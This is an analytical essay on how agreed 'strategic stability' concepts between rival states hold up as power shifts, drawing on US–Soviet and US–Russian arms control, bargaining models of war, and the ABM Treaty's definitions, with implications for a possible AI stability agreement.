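# Keeping a shared AI stability concept intact as the balance of power changes

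## What a shared stability concept is and why shifts in power strain it

A shared stability concept is an account, agreed between rival states, of which weapons or actions make war between them more likely. Governments use it to decide what to limit, what to report to each other and what to leave alone. The best-known example is the joint definition of "strategic stability" that the United States and the Soviet Union wrote into a June 1990 statement on nuclear arms control. An AI stability concept would be an agreed account of which AI capabilities or actions make conflict or disaster more likely. The United States and China adopted stability language of their own in May 2026, and that year they also agreed to hold talks on AI.

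Agreements on what counts as stabilising have a weakness even when both sides act in good faith. Two rivals agree on a concept that suits their strengths at the time. When one of them grows stronger, terms that used to burden both sides about equally start to favour one of them. The relevant change is in relative capability, meaning how strong one side is compared with the other in the field the agreement covers. Can an agreed concept survive such a change, and does the way the parties write it make any difference?

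### First strikes and survivable forces

Most of the vocabulary of stability comes from nuclear strategy. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on the economist Thomas Schelling, examines whether nuclear strategy also holds lessons for the United States and China as technological rivals.

Schelling and Morton Halperin set out the basic worry in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). If nuclear war looks unavoidable, the side that fires first has a large advantage, because it can destroy many of the other side's weapons before they leave the ground. (Strategists call an attack on weapons rather than cities a counterforce strike.) Both sides know this, so both keep their forces ready to fire at short notice, and in a crisis each may attack only because it thinks the other is about to. Schelling and Halperin wanted each side's reasons for starting a war to be weaker than its reasons for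 holding back. They also wanted the balance to be "reasonably secure against shocks, alarms and perturbations", as quoted in *Negotiating Primacy*, a history of the US–Soviet Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START).

Their remedy was survivable forces, weapons that an attacker cannot find or destroy in time, such as missiles on submarines at sea. Wilson (2019) writes in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* that superpowers are less likely to fight if they protect their weapons for use in retaliation. When both sides have such forces, they are in a state of mutual vulnerability, since neither can escape devastating retaliation, whoever fires first. Many arms control theorists distrusted missile defence because a system too weak to stop a full attack might still stop retaliation from a country that had already lost most of its missiles.

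The number of warheads on each missile matters too, for a reason Arbatov (2019) explains in *Nuclear Deterrence*. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has ten missiles in known silos, each missile carries ten warheads, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. The side that fires first can then destroy all ten of the other's missiles with two of its own. If each missile carries only one warhead, the temptation to strike first disappears, because an attacker who fires all ten missiles destroys five and has none left, while the victim still has five.

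People have used "strategic stability" in several senses, some much broader than others. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) reports that Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary at the New START talks, distinguished three broad uses of the term. In the narrowest, a relationship is stable when neither side has reason to fire its nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to enlarge its arsenal (arms race stability). Crisis stability is the core of this narrow sense.

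Not every strategist thought such a condition required cooperation. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) describes the futurist Herman Kahn's belief that the United States could reduce nuclear risk as far as possible by choosing its own offensive and defensive forces well. His critics replied that a choice that looks prudent to one superpower can give the other a reason to arm or attack. The argument for a shared concept rests on their view that stability depends on both sides, so neither can produce it alone.

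### Whose weapons count as the problem

Almost any weapon is stabilising in one respect and destabilising in another. A large missile in a silo threatens the other side's silos and is itself an easy target. A missile on a submarine is stabilising because it is hard to find, but it may in time become accurate enough to destroy silos, which would be destabilising. Someone has to decide which property matters more, and that decision usually burdens one side more than the other.

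In 1980, by American estimates, the Soviet Union kept 75 percent of its strategic warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles and 20 percent on submarines. The United States had 24 percent on land and 50 percent at sea. A definition of stability that treated large land-based missiles as the chief danger would therefore count mainly against Soviet forces, and the Reagan administration brought that definition to the START talks. A Soviet general complained that the Americans had discovered "a new concept of stability, namely, Soviet heavy missiles". The Soviet definition was slanted too, emphasising missile defences and long-range cruise missiles, where the United States was ahead. Schelling and Halperin's argument supports both complaints, so neither government had to lie about the theory to reach its definition.

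*Negotiating Primacy* follows five disputes from the opening positions of 1985 to the START I treaty of 1991. The American position won on three: the treaty did not link offensive cuts to missile defence, it singled out heavy missiles for special cuts, and it set generous rules for cruise missiles on aircraft. The dispute over sea-launched cruise missiles ended in a compromise that favoured the United States. The Soviet Union won on mobile land-based missiles, though it had to accept limits on where they could be based. *Negotiating Primacy* concludes that the treaty was the victory of one conception of stability over another. Arbatov takes the older, more charitable view that START I embodied all the principles the two sides had agreed on.

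Both readings have some merit. Any theory of crisis stability would count a ten-warhead missile in a silo at a known location as a bad weapon, and *Negotiating Primacy* grants that cutting such missiles was a legitimate aim. The treaty was slanted because of what it didn't restrict. A shared concept is awkward to maintain because what each side must give up depends on what it owns, and that changes over time.

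### The commitment problem

The standard explanation of why the two sides can't simply agree on terms that allow for the change comes from work on the causes of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) observes that war wastes resources, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He calls the set of such settlements the bargaining range. Write *p* for A's chance of winning, and *a* and *b* for the resources A and B would lose by fighting, as fractions of the prize. If both sides are indifferent to risk, any share for A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is better for both than war.

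Suppose two sides, A and B, are dividing 100, and a contest over it would use up 10 from each side. At even odds, A can expect to win 50 but would use up 10, so it accepts nothing below 40. B also accepts nothing below 40, so it will leave A at most 60. This range of acceptable shares for A rises and falls with A's odds of winning.

| A's odds of winning | Shares for A that both sides accept | Shares that were also acceptable at even odds |
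|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 to 60 | 40 to 60 |
| 60% | 50 to 70 | 50 to 60 |
| 75% | 65 to 85 | none |

If A's odds rise to 60 percent, any fixed share between 50 and 60 survives. If they rise to 75 percent, no fixed share the parties could have agreed on at the start survives. The range is 20 wide, the sum of the two sides' costs, and a fixed share lasts only while the shift in power is smaller than this joint cost of breakdown. Even within that limit, the choice of share matters. An equal split is the least A will accept once its odds reach 60 percent. A share of 60 would last until A's odds reached 70 percent, but B would have to concede the most it could accept at the outset. Higher costs of breakdown widen the range. In Fearon's own version of the example, each side pays 20 to fight, so the shares from 55 to 70 survive even a rise to 75 percent.

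The problem arises because A cannot bind itself to go on accepting its old share. No authority above the two states can hold A to such a promise, and once A is stronger it has every reason to ask for more. B can foresee this. In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, not because it expects an attack later. Preventive war is rational for the declining side when *δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising side's odds of winning a war before and after the shift, *c* is the declining side's cost of war, and *δ* (between 0 and 1) is the weight the declining side gives to the next period compared with the present one. This can happen even when both sides know everything about each other's strength and motives. Fearon's historical illustration is Russia before 1914. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint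 in the Balkans to calm Germany and Austria, but a stronger Russia would have had no reason to keep the promise. Fearon does not claim that this alone caused the First World War.

Powell (2006) generalizes the point in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one round to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. In the example, the surplus is 100 − 40 − 40, or 20 again. Under this condition, the speed of the shift matters. A rise of 25 points in one step exceeds the surplus, but if the rise is spread over five steps of 5 points, no single step does, although a patient declining side can add up the steps and object to the total.

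The nuclear terms fit the same arithmetic. Suppose that striking first adds 5 points to a side's odds. At even odds, A now needs a share of at least 45 to leave B alone, and B will let A have no more than 55. The range both accept has halved, and a shift of more than 10 points would undo any fixed share. Powell traces this to the same mechanism, because a state that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which is itself a shift in power. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often eliminated the range, even in July 1914, and thinks they more likely narrow it and make other causes of war worse. Either way, survivable forces calm a crisis and leave an agreement more room to absorb change.

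Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts exceedingly rare, but a lead in one technology can open faster than a lead in national income. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state does not limit its own future strength before the other side becomes alarmed. States sometimes accept demilitarised zones or give up weapons programmes to avoid causing such alarm, and Fearon also allows that a rising state may gain by restraining itself. The difficulty is finding a source of strength that the rising state can give up and the other side can confirm is gone.

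*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI. It claims that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state develops artificial superintelligence. The post adds no new evidence. The weight its claim deserves depends on how sudden the military advantage would be and whether the rival could see it coming.

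### Where the model fits a shared concept badly

A shared concept, such as a common understanding of what might start a war by accident, can benefit both sides at once, and one side's use of it takes nothing from the other. The model instead describes the division of a prize, where if A receives 60, B receives 40. The sides compete over the burdens that follow from the concept, so the model describes a quarrel over whose missiles to cut much better than it describes an agreement that neither side wants a false alarm.

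The loss from breakdown is also hard to estimate. In Fearon's model breakdown means war, but walking away from a definition may mean an unpleasant summit and some bad press. If each side would lose 2 instead of 10, the range at even odds runs only from 48 to 52, and a shift of 5 points is enough that no fixed term is acceptable to both sides before and after it. If the parties believe that losing the concept would make nuclear war appreciably more likely, the expected loss is enormous and the concept could outlast a large change in power. So the durability of a concept depends partly on what its users think would happen without it, and they may disagree about that as well.

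The model also simplifies how shared concepts fail, because in it a side either accepts the terms or fights. In practice, a government can keep using a term after dropping its meaning or losing the argument. A weaker party can have good reasons to keep using a term that no longer favours it. Mikhail Gorbachev knew the Soviet concessions in START were lopsided and complained about it, yet he went on describing the result as strategic stability. *Negotiating Primacy* gives several reasons. He thought marginal advantages were meaningless when both sides could destroy each other, he needed relief from military spending and later Western money, and the language saved face while leaving a basis for the next round of talks.

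States are also less unified than A and B. Experts in the Soviet Foreign Ministry thought their country's reliance on vulnerable silos was dangerous and welcomed some of the changes Washington wanted. The Soviet Air Force supported loose counting rules for bombers while it hoped for new aircraft, then turned against the treaty in late 1991 when it became clear that there would be no money for them. A concept can gain supporters inside the rival government and lose them for reasons that have little to do with the balance between the two states.

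The model also understates the problem, because the prize in it usually has no effect on the next contest, whereas limits on weapons do, and so would limits on AI capabilities. Fearon treats this as a separate commitment problem and gives the example of strategic territory, where a concession now weakens a state's bargaining position later. Powell, drawing on Fearon's later work, finds that such bargaining can proceed peacefully through a series of small concessions but may break down when one concession produces a sudden jump in power. Parties to an AI agreement would want to know which of the things they were limiting might produce such a jump.

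### Three tests of durability

Because a concept can fail quietly, it is not enough to ask whether the document still exists. Durability comes down to three separate tests:

- the text is still in force;
- both sides still give it the same meaning;
- it still affects what they do.

A stability concept can be written into a treaty and greatly change what states do, even if the parties don't agree on what it means. START I's preamble named strengthening strategic stability as a shared interest, and the treaty required the Soviet Union to cut its heaviest missiles from 308 to 154. Yet if *Negotiating Primacy* is right, the United States and the Soviet Union had never meant the same thing by "strategic stability".

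The third test needs care because restraint that would have happened anyway is weak evidence for a shared concept. In September 1991, two months after signing START I, the United States withdrew its nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles from day-to-day service. It acted on its own initiative, after years of refusing to put those weapons under the treaty's main limits.

### Four ways of protecting an agreed concept

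Negotiators have four main devices for making a concept last. Each protects against one kind of failure but makes another more likely, and early versions of all four appeared in the START talks.

An operational definition specifies what to measure and which results comply with the rule. It is meant to prevent drift, since a number is harder to reinterpret than an adjective, but the number may not match the danger. Under START I, each of the first 150 American bombers equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads, though the B-52 could carry 20. Bombers with other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead each, however many they carried. An internal Soviet analysis estimated that, under a formal limit of 6,000 warheads, the United States would be able to deploy more than 8,300 and the Soviet Union 7,380. Both sides could follow such a rule exactly while their deployed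 warheads increased. A rule for AI based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, would raise the same question about whatever the count left out.

Joint review is a scheduled meeting or standing commission in which the parties interpret, update or amend their agreement to keep it from becoming outdated. In the example, it replaces a fixed share with one that can change before either side prefers a contest. But each review reopens the bargaining, and the side that has grown stronger bargains from that strength. Review can also turn into talks that restrict nothing. In 1987, one Soviet proposal called for both sides to strictly observe the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and take their disagreements to a commission. The United States instead offered briefings, exchanges of data, observation of some tests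 and visits to missile defence sites, without prohibiting any particular activity. Under that offer, the Soviet Union would have learned a good deal about the American programme but would not have been able to stop any of it.

A linkage clause makes one commitment depend on another commitment, or on the other side's conduct. It is meant to stop a party from keeping the parts of a bargain that suit it and discarding the rest. Fearon notes that joining issues together can also, in principle, let states compromise where a single issue seems to allow no compromise. The danger is that trouble in one area spreads to all the others, or that enforcing the link would do too much harm to the side that insists on it. The Soviet Union began by making offensive cuts conditional on new limits on space weapons, including missile defence. It loosened the condition in stages and dropped it in September 1989.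 Only a unilateral statement remained, saying that Moscow could treat an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as grounds for leaving START I. By then the Soviet economy was collapsing, and a threat to walk away from the talks would have been hard to believe.

Flexible wording is language left general on purpose, so that each side can accept it and apply it to new circumstances. It is meant to keep a shared concept from collapsing at the first surprise, but it also makes it easy for the two sides to mean different things by the same word. In January 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their new talks would aim at "strengthening strategic stability", although Washington held that missile defences would strengthen it and Moscow held that they would wreck it. Four years later Gorbachev suggested to President George H. W. Bush that they set that argument aside for the time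 being. The phrase went into the preamble of START I in 1991 with the argument still unsettled.

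## The 1990 US–Soviet definition and how its two users came to disagree

The United States and the Soviet Union jointly defined strategic stability in a statement of 1 June 1990, which set out aims for the talks that would follow START I, a treaty they were still negotiating. The last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. By then, officials in Washington and Moscow meant different things by "strategic stability", and they may always have.

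### What the two sides agreed in June 1990

The full text (Bush Library, 1990) sets out four aims. The two governments would seek agreements to "improve survivability" and "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike". They would also establish "an appropriate relationship between strategic offenses and defenses" and reduce "the concentration of warheads on strategic delivery vehicles", meaning the missiles and bombers that carry them.

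Each side could find its main complaint about the other in this list. The passage on warheads mentioned heavy missiles and land-based missiles with several warheads each, which were the core of the Soviet force. The passage on defences was relevant to the American missile defence programme. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, Gorbachev's advisers hoped to use the new talks to fix what they disliked in START I, including the counting rules for bombers and the lack of limits on missile defences and accurate American weapons.

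The two sides set no measure for any of the four parts. They did not specify how many warheads per missile would count as concentrated, what share of a force should be able to survive an attack, or how to test whether a missile defence was inappropriate. They set no review date, and the new talks were to begin "at the earliest practical date" after START was signed. They also agreed on no consequence for departing from the principles. Their one exact commitment was to tell each other every January, for as long as START lasted, how they planned to change the size of their strategic forces that year.

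Later readers have found more in the statement than it contains. Arbatov's memo *Updating the Concept of Strategic Stability*, written 28 years afterwards, paraphrases the third part as a "mutually acceptable" relationship between offence and defence, but the original word is "appropriate". Each government could decide for itself what was appropriate, whereas Arbatov's wording would give each side a veto. The two governments still hadn't settled their argument over missile defence by June 1990, and "appropriate" allowed both to sign without settling it.

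The 1990 statement's main principles concern the properties of weapons, such as whether they can survive an attack, and it contains no promise about threats. A country could keep all its missiles safe on submarines and still threaten to use one if it was losing a conventional war. Troitskiy (2021), a political scientist at the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, nevertheless reads the statement as a promise to avoid nuclear brinkmanship. A first strike is aimed at the other side's nuclear forces, whereas first use includes firing a single small weapon on a battlefield. Arbatov's memo proposes adding first use to the definition, which implies that the definition didn't already cover it.

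### The principles of 2000 and the declaration of 2002

Ten years later the Soviet Union was gone, and Russia's economy and conventional forces were weak. Zolotarev (2017), in *Strategic Stability Revisited*, describes the reversal from a Russian point of view. During the Cold War NATO expected to need nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war in Europe, and afterwards Russia did. In 1993 Russia dropped the Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Arbatov remarks that nobody had taken the Soviet pledge seriously, but everyone believed Russia when it withdrew the pledge.

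On 4 June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed on sixteen principles, published in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Principles of Strategic Stability* (2000). The principles emphasise deterrence and the ABM Treaty, which the presidents called "a cornerstone of strategic stability". They don't mention first strikes, survivable weapons or the number of warheads on a missile. Clinton and Putin also agreed that offensive arms "cannot be considered in isolation" from defensive ones. The much stronger Soviet Union had failed to get that link written into START I in 1991, so on paper Russia did better in 2000.

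In Clinton's favor, the presidents also called the spread of missiles to other countries a potentially significant change in the strategic situation and noted that the ABM Treaty allowed the parties to consider such changes. Washington could cite those points to seek amendments to the treaty, and Moscow could cite the others to refuse them.

The sixteen principles of 2000 are also the obvious test of Arbatov's claim that the 1990 statement was the first and last joint definition. In his 2019 essay he goes further and says that the two governments "formally invoked" the concept for the last time in 1990. That can't be right if invoking a concept means appealing to it, since two presidents put the term in the title of a joint statement ten years later. The narrower claim about a definition is more defensible, because no one could work out from the 2000 principles whether a given missile was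 stabilising. Even so, the 2000 statement was more definite on missile defence, since it referred to a treaty with actual limits rather than an "appropriate relationship". Arbatov's memo also calls the 1990 definition "legal", which overstates its status, since it was a statement of aims for future talks and not a treaty.

Eighteen months after the presidents had called the ABM Treaty a cornerstone, the United States announced that it was leaving it. Russia called this a mistake and did little else. In May 2002, Putin and President George W. Bush issued the *Joint Declaration on New Strategic Relationship* (Acronym Institute, 2002). Its section on missile defence and arms reductions uses the phrase "strategic security" and does not mention strategic stability. The two presidents announced that the era in which their countries saw each other as enemies had ended. They promised to exchange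 information on missile defence, to let each other's officials watch tests, and to study joint projects. The first two promises closely resemble what Washington had offered in 1987 while refusing to accept limits.

The presidents also said they would cut offensive weapons to the lowest level consistent with their own security requirements and their obligations to allies. A separate treaty brought each side's strategic warheads down to between 1,700 and 2,200. Russia could object to American missile defences in a new Consultative Group for Strategic Security, which the foreign and defence ministers were to chair, but it had no power to stop them. Zolotarev quotes another Russian analyst, Sergei Kortunov, who judged in 2003 that Washington had begun to treat Russia as a partner that would be unable to respond adequately for the foreseeable future. The 2002 declaration is what one would expect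 if Kortunov was right.

### The wider Russian meaning and the talks of 2021

Russia began to rearm in earnest after 2011. Arbatov describes a programme of 400 new intercontinental missiles and eight missile submarines. In March 2018 Putin presented several new strategic weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a hypersonic glider and a long-range nuclear torpedo. Russia was also building accurate long-range conventional missiles, which it had complained about when only the United States had many of them.

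In the same period Russian officials applied the language of stability to more and more things. McDowell's *Stability by Any Other Name* traces the change through official documents. The 2010 military doctrine lists attempts to destabilise individual states and to undermine strategic stability as a single item among the main dangers to Russia. McDowell thinks this refers to the "colour revolutions", the uprisings that brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005. The doctrine also names missile defences, weapons in space and precision non-nuclear weapons. In 2011 Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the United Nations that imbalances in conventional arms mattered too. The 2014 doctrine added the use of information technology against a country's sovereignty or political independence.

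Part of this rests on McDowell's interpretation. The 2014 doctrine uses the words "strategic stability" only once and otherwise refers to "global and regional stability", which he treats as a substitute. The older meaning also survived, since the 2010 doctrine gives the armed forces the task of maintaining strategic stability together with nuclear deterrence. Some of the additions fit the 1990 principles, because missile defences, precise conventional weapons and cyberattacks on nuclear command systems might weaken a country's ability to retaliate. Others, such as street protests in a neighbouring capital, don't fit because they don't affect that ability.

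When Putin met President Joe Biden in June 2021, Russia was stronger than it had been in 2002 and the two governments were further apart on what to discuss. The two presidents declared that nuclear war "must never be fought" and agreed to restart talks, called the Strategic Stability Dialogue. Russia wanted the next agreement to cover missile defence, precise conventional weapons and space weapons. The United States wanted to restrict the talks to offensive nuclear weapons, including Russia's large stockpile of shorter-range ones. In October 2021 Troitskiy found only limited agreement on how to proceed. Russia sent troops into Ukraine in February 2022.

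Troitskiy compares the 2021 declaration unfavourably with the 1990 statement because Biden and Putin did not rule out using nuclear weapons as a last resort. The two governments hadn't ruled that out in 1990 either. The more important difference is that the 2021 declaration gave no guidance on which weapons to build or cut. The 1990 statement's guidance was loose, but an official who followed it would at least have preferred a missile with one warhead to a missile with ten.

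### The end of New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts its decline. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to observe the limits. In 2025 he offered to observe the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but President Donald Trump did not commit. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

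The two arsenals were then about equal. *No limits, no inspections* (Fox News, 2026) gives expert estimates of roughly 4,000 warheads for each country, about 1,700 of them deployed. American officials cited the growth of China's arsenal. *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026) reports figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute showing that China had at least 600 warheads and had been adding about 100 a year since 2023. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said that "a bilateral treaty with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate in 2026". He also objected that New START left Russia's tactical nuclear weapons unlimited. China refused to join any talks while its arsenal was so much smaller than the other two, and Russia replied that Britain and France should then be included as well.

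The argument in 2026 was about which countries and weapons a treaty should cover, and the 1990 principles played little visible part in it. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov did promise a responsible approach to nuclear stability, but he added that Russia would be guided mainly by its own interests.

Accounts of what came next conflict. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When asked whether the two sides had agreed to keep to the old terms during negotiations, the White House press secretary answered "Not to my knowledge". In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, gave his government's explanation in Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026): Washington wanted to be free to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", presumably its capacity to deploy more warheads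 at short notice. In August, after six months without limits, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined to hold talks in current conditions.

### Which principles each side abandoned

The 1990 statement contains no procedure for withdrawal, so neither government had to withdraw from it. Arbatov argues that both departed from it anyway. He says the American missile defence programme conflicts with the principle on offence and defence, and that Russia's new heavy missile, Sarmat, ignores the principles on survivability and on fewer warheads per missile. The charge against the United States depends on reading "appropriate" in the principle on offence and defence as "acceptable to Russia". The charge against Russia is easier to prove, because Sarmat will carry many warheads and sit in silos, and START I had banned new types of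 heavy missile.

Yet Arbatov also shows that by 2019 the two arsenals were much closer to the 1990 principles than on the eve of START I. The treaties had cut the permitted number of warheads about sixfold. The ratio of warheads to delivery vehicles had fallen from five to one to two to one, and the share of weapons with a good chance of surviving an attack had risen from 30–40 percent to 60–70 percent. In the models of a nuclear exchange that he cites, an attacker can destroy at most half of the other side's force and must use 20 percent more weapons than it destroys. If each side had 1,000 weapons, the attacker would fire 600 to destroy 500 and would have 400 left against the victim's 500.

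So the forces became more stable even as the two sides stopped agreeing on what stability meant. Arbatov credits the treaties and the principles behind them. But the end of the Cold War had also made arsenals of more than 20,000 weapons on each side look absurd to both governments, and they might have made deep cuts without any agreed theory. The new makeup of the forces, with fewer warheads on each missile and more weapons that are hard to find, is better evidence of the concept's influence than the smaller totals.

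### Why the two meanings diverged

There are four possible explanations for the disagreement: power may have shifted between the two countries, new technology may have made the wording outdated, domestic politics may have stripped the term of its meaning, or the two sides may never have shared a concept. All four can be partly true, but they differ on when the disagreement should have begun and which parts of the 1990 statement should have failed.

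If the balance of power caused the disagreement, the stronger side should have dropped the terms that restrained it, and done so when the weaker side could do least about it. The American treatment of missile defence fits this well, as does Russia's behaviour after it recovered. *Negotiating Primacy* suggests that Russia's later demands can be seen as an attempt to win back some of what Gorbachev had conceded, which a state might be expected to try once it can ask for more.

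The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty does not fit this explanation well. Russia was already very weak when Clinton reaffirmed the treaty in June 2000, and it did not become dramatically weaker before Bush announced the withdrawal in December 2001. The administration in Washington had changed, and the new one had come out early in favour of a national missile defence. Russian weakness meant that withdrawing would have few consequences for the United States, but that had been true for years. Arbatov's account raises a second difficulty. Nuclear parity had usually helped negotiations in the 1970s and 1980s, and by 2019 the two sides' capabilities and doctrines were again becoming more alike, yet they had gone eight years without discussing a successor to New START. That treaty's expiry in 2026 does involve a shift in power, but the country gaining power had never been a party to the concept.

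New technology explains less of the disagreement than some analysts suggest. Zolotarev argues that precise conventional weapons, hypersonic missiles and better missile defences call for a wider reading of strategic stability. Conventional weapons do pose a real military problem. Arbatov thinks that ordinary cruise missiles could already destroy early-warning radars, submarines in port and bombers on the ground, though he is unsure whether conventional weapons could destroy hardened silos or find mobile missiles. But under the 1990 principle on first strikes, anything that threatens the other side's ability to retaliate counts against stability, whether it is nuclear or not, and the two governments had expressly left room in the planned talks for "development of new technologies". They could have brought cruise missiles under the existing principle. Troitskiy adds that the United States and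 Russia can hardly treat these weapons as beyond their control, since they built them. The quarrel over missile defence was also older than the 1990 statement.

Troitskiy attributes the disagreement to both governments coming to fear something other than a first strike. He accepts that missile defence began the erosion in the 1990s, but he believes the two sides could have negotiated a solution. In the 2010s, he argues, the Kremlin thought the West was trying to overthrow it and saw nuclear threats as a way to deter the attempt. Russian policymakers therefore saw the narrow definition as a trick to "declaw the Russian bear". The American government feared that irrational regimes with nuclear weapons might not respond to ordinary deterrence. The Trump administration's 2018 nuclear review kept open the option of using nuclear weapons against some such states, and the United States then put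 a low-yield warhead on a submarine missile. In the version of his argument written for PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, Troitskiy calls preserving the balance of power "a lame excuse", arguing that two unequal countries can still avoid nuclear brinkmanship.

The documents McDowell examined give good support to the Russian half of this theory. Fear for the regime explains why Russian officials would count colour revolutions or foreign information campaigns as threats to stability. Conventional weakness does not explain this, though it can explain why Russia would threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a war. The American half is weaker, because concern about other countries' missiles appears in the joint principles of 2000, well before the period Troitskiy emphasises, and at that time it coexisted with support for the ABM Treaty. Troitskiy also makes claims about the Kremlin's motives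 that public doctrine cannot prove.

The most radical explanation is that the two sides never shared a meaning. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that both governments used the term as "rhetorical window dressing" for aims they already had, and that the American version prevailed because the United States could hold out longer. How the two sides adopted the term supports this. President Ronald Reagan did not mention stability when he proposed the START talks in November 1981. He took up the word the following spring, under pressure from the nuclear freeze movement, after his secretary of state had urged a proposal that would "put you on the side of the Angels". Soviet negotiators preferred the slogan "equality and equal security" until 1983, when Reagan announced his missile defence programme and strategic stability became a useful argument against it.

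The best evidence concerns mobile missiles. American officials privately acknowledged that these could be much harder to destroy than missiles in silos, which made them desirable by the logic of crisis stability. But the officials objected to the Soviet ones because the United States had no good way to target them. The United States eventually allowed mobile missiles in START I, partly because it was planning its own.

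This evidence comes from the START negotiations, and *Negotiating Primacy* treats the June 1990 statement only briefly, as a commitment to another round of talks. The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether the officials who drafted the statement meant what they wrote. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty throughout the 1990s, when Russia could have done little to punish it for leaving, which counts against the view that the concept was only ever for show. Clinton may have valued the principle, or he may simply have had no missile defence worth deploying. American records of the internal debate over the treaty could help settle which. Drafting notes from both governments in 1990 would show whether anyone had tried to define an "appropriate relationship".

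The evidence so far suggests that the parts of the statement failed for different reasons. The two sides never agreed on what the offence–defence clause required, and the United States acted on its own reading once a president wanted to. Russia returned to heavy missiles as it rearmed, and it broadened the idea of stability to cover political upheaval because it feared for its own government. The aim of removing the incentive for a first strike has lasted best, and it required the least agreement about which side's weapons had to be eliminated.

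## The ABM Treaty: exact definitions and new technology

The 1990 statement did not define "an appropriate relationship" between offence and defence, although the United States and the Soviet Union already had a treaty that specified it in numbers. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles and allowed each side two defended sites, which a 1974 protocol cut to one. Each site could have no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors, the missiles that destroy incoming warheads.

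The negotiators were just as exact about radars. They defined a radar's "potential" as its average power in watts multiplied by the area of its antenna in square metres. They restricted the use of modern radars with a potential above three million. A radar with an average power of 20,000 watts and an antenna of 150 square metres would be exactly at the limit.

### What counted as an ABM system

Article II of the treaty defines an ABM system by its purpose, which is to stop strategic ballistic missiles, or parts of them, in flight. It then lists the components, with such a system "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Each of these counted if a government had built and deployed it to stop missiles, or if it was of a type "tested in an ABM mode". The second condition stopped governments from escaping the limits by calling an interceptor something else.

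Article V barred both sides from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Article VI barred them from giving other weapons, such as anti-aircraft missiles, the ability to stop strategic missiles, and from testing those weapons in an ABM mode.

The treaty did not define "tested in an ABM mode". In April 1972 the American delegation announced its understanding of the phrase, printed in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). An interceptor would meet the description if it flew against a target that behaved like a strategic missile, flew in conjunction with a test of an ABM interceptor or radar, or climbed higher than an air defence weapon needs to. The two governments agreed on criteria in 1978 but kept them secret.

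The treaty did not define "strategic ballistic missile" either. The negotiators knew which missiles they meant because a companion agreement limited those missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000), they included a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres.

The negotiators also had to provide for inventions they could not describe. Agreed Statement D, one of seven interpretations that the delegations initialled with the treaty, covers ABM systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. If either side created one, specific limits on it "would be subject to discussion" in the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's permanent body for questions of compliance, and then to agreement as an amendment. In *Broad Interpretation*, a 1987 memo, Paul Nitze recalled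 that he and the other American negotiators couldn't define components whose technology they did not yet understand, so they tried to ban anything that could substitute for the listed ones. They failed, he wrote, and Statement D was the compromise.

### The dispute of 1985

On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the ABM Treaty allowed the development and testing of defences based on new physical concepts and barred only their deployment. This reading would have given more freedom to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence programme. Until then the administration had told Congress and its allies that the treaty banned such tests of space-based systems.

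McFarlane's interpretation became known as the broad one and the older interpretation as the narrow one. The names are confusing, because the narrow interpretation bans more. On the narrow interpretation, Article II defines an ABM system by its function, and "currently" introduces a list of the components in use in 1972. A laser in space that can destroy missiles is then an ABM system, and Article V forbids testing it there. On the broad interpretation, the list is part of the definition, so Article V covers only the kinds of component on the list, and Statement D governs everything else. Statement D applies to systems that "are created in the future", and both governments accepted that creating something can include developing and testing it. Only deployment would therefore need the other side's agreement.

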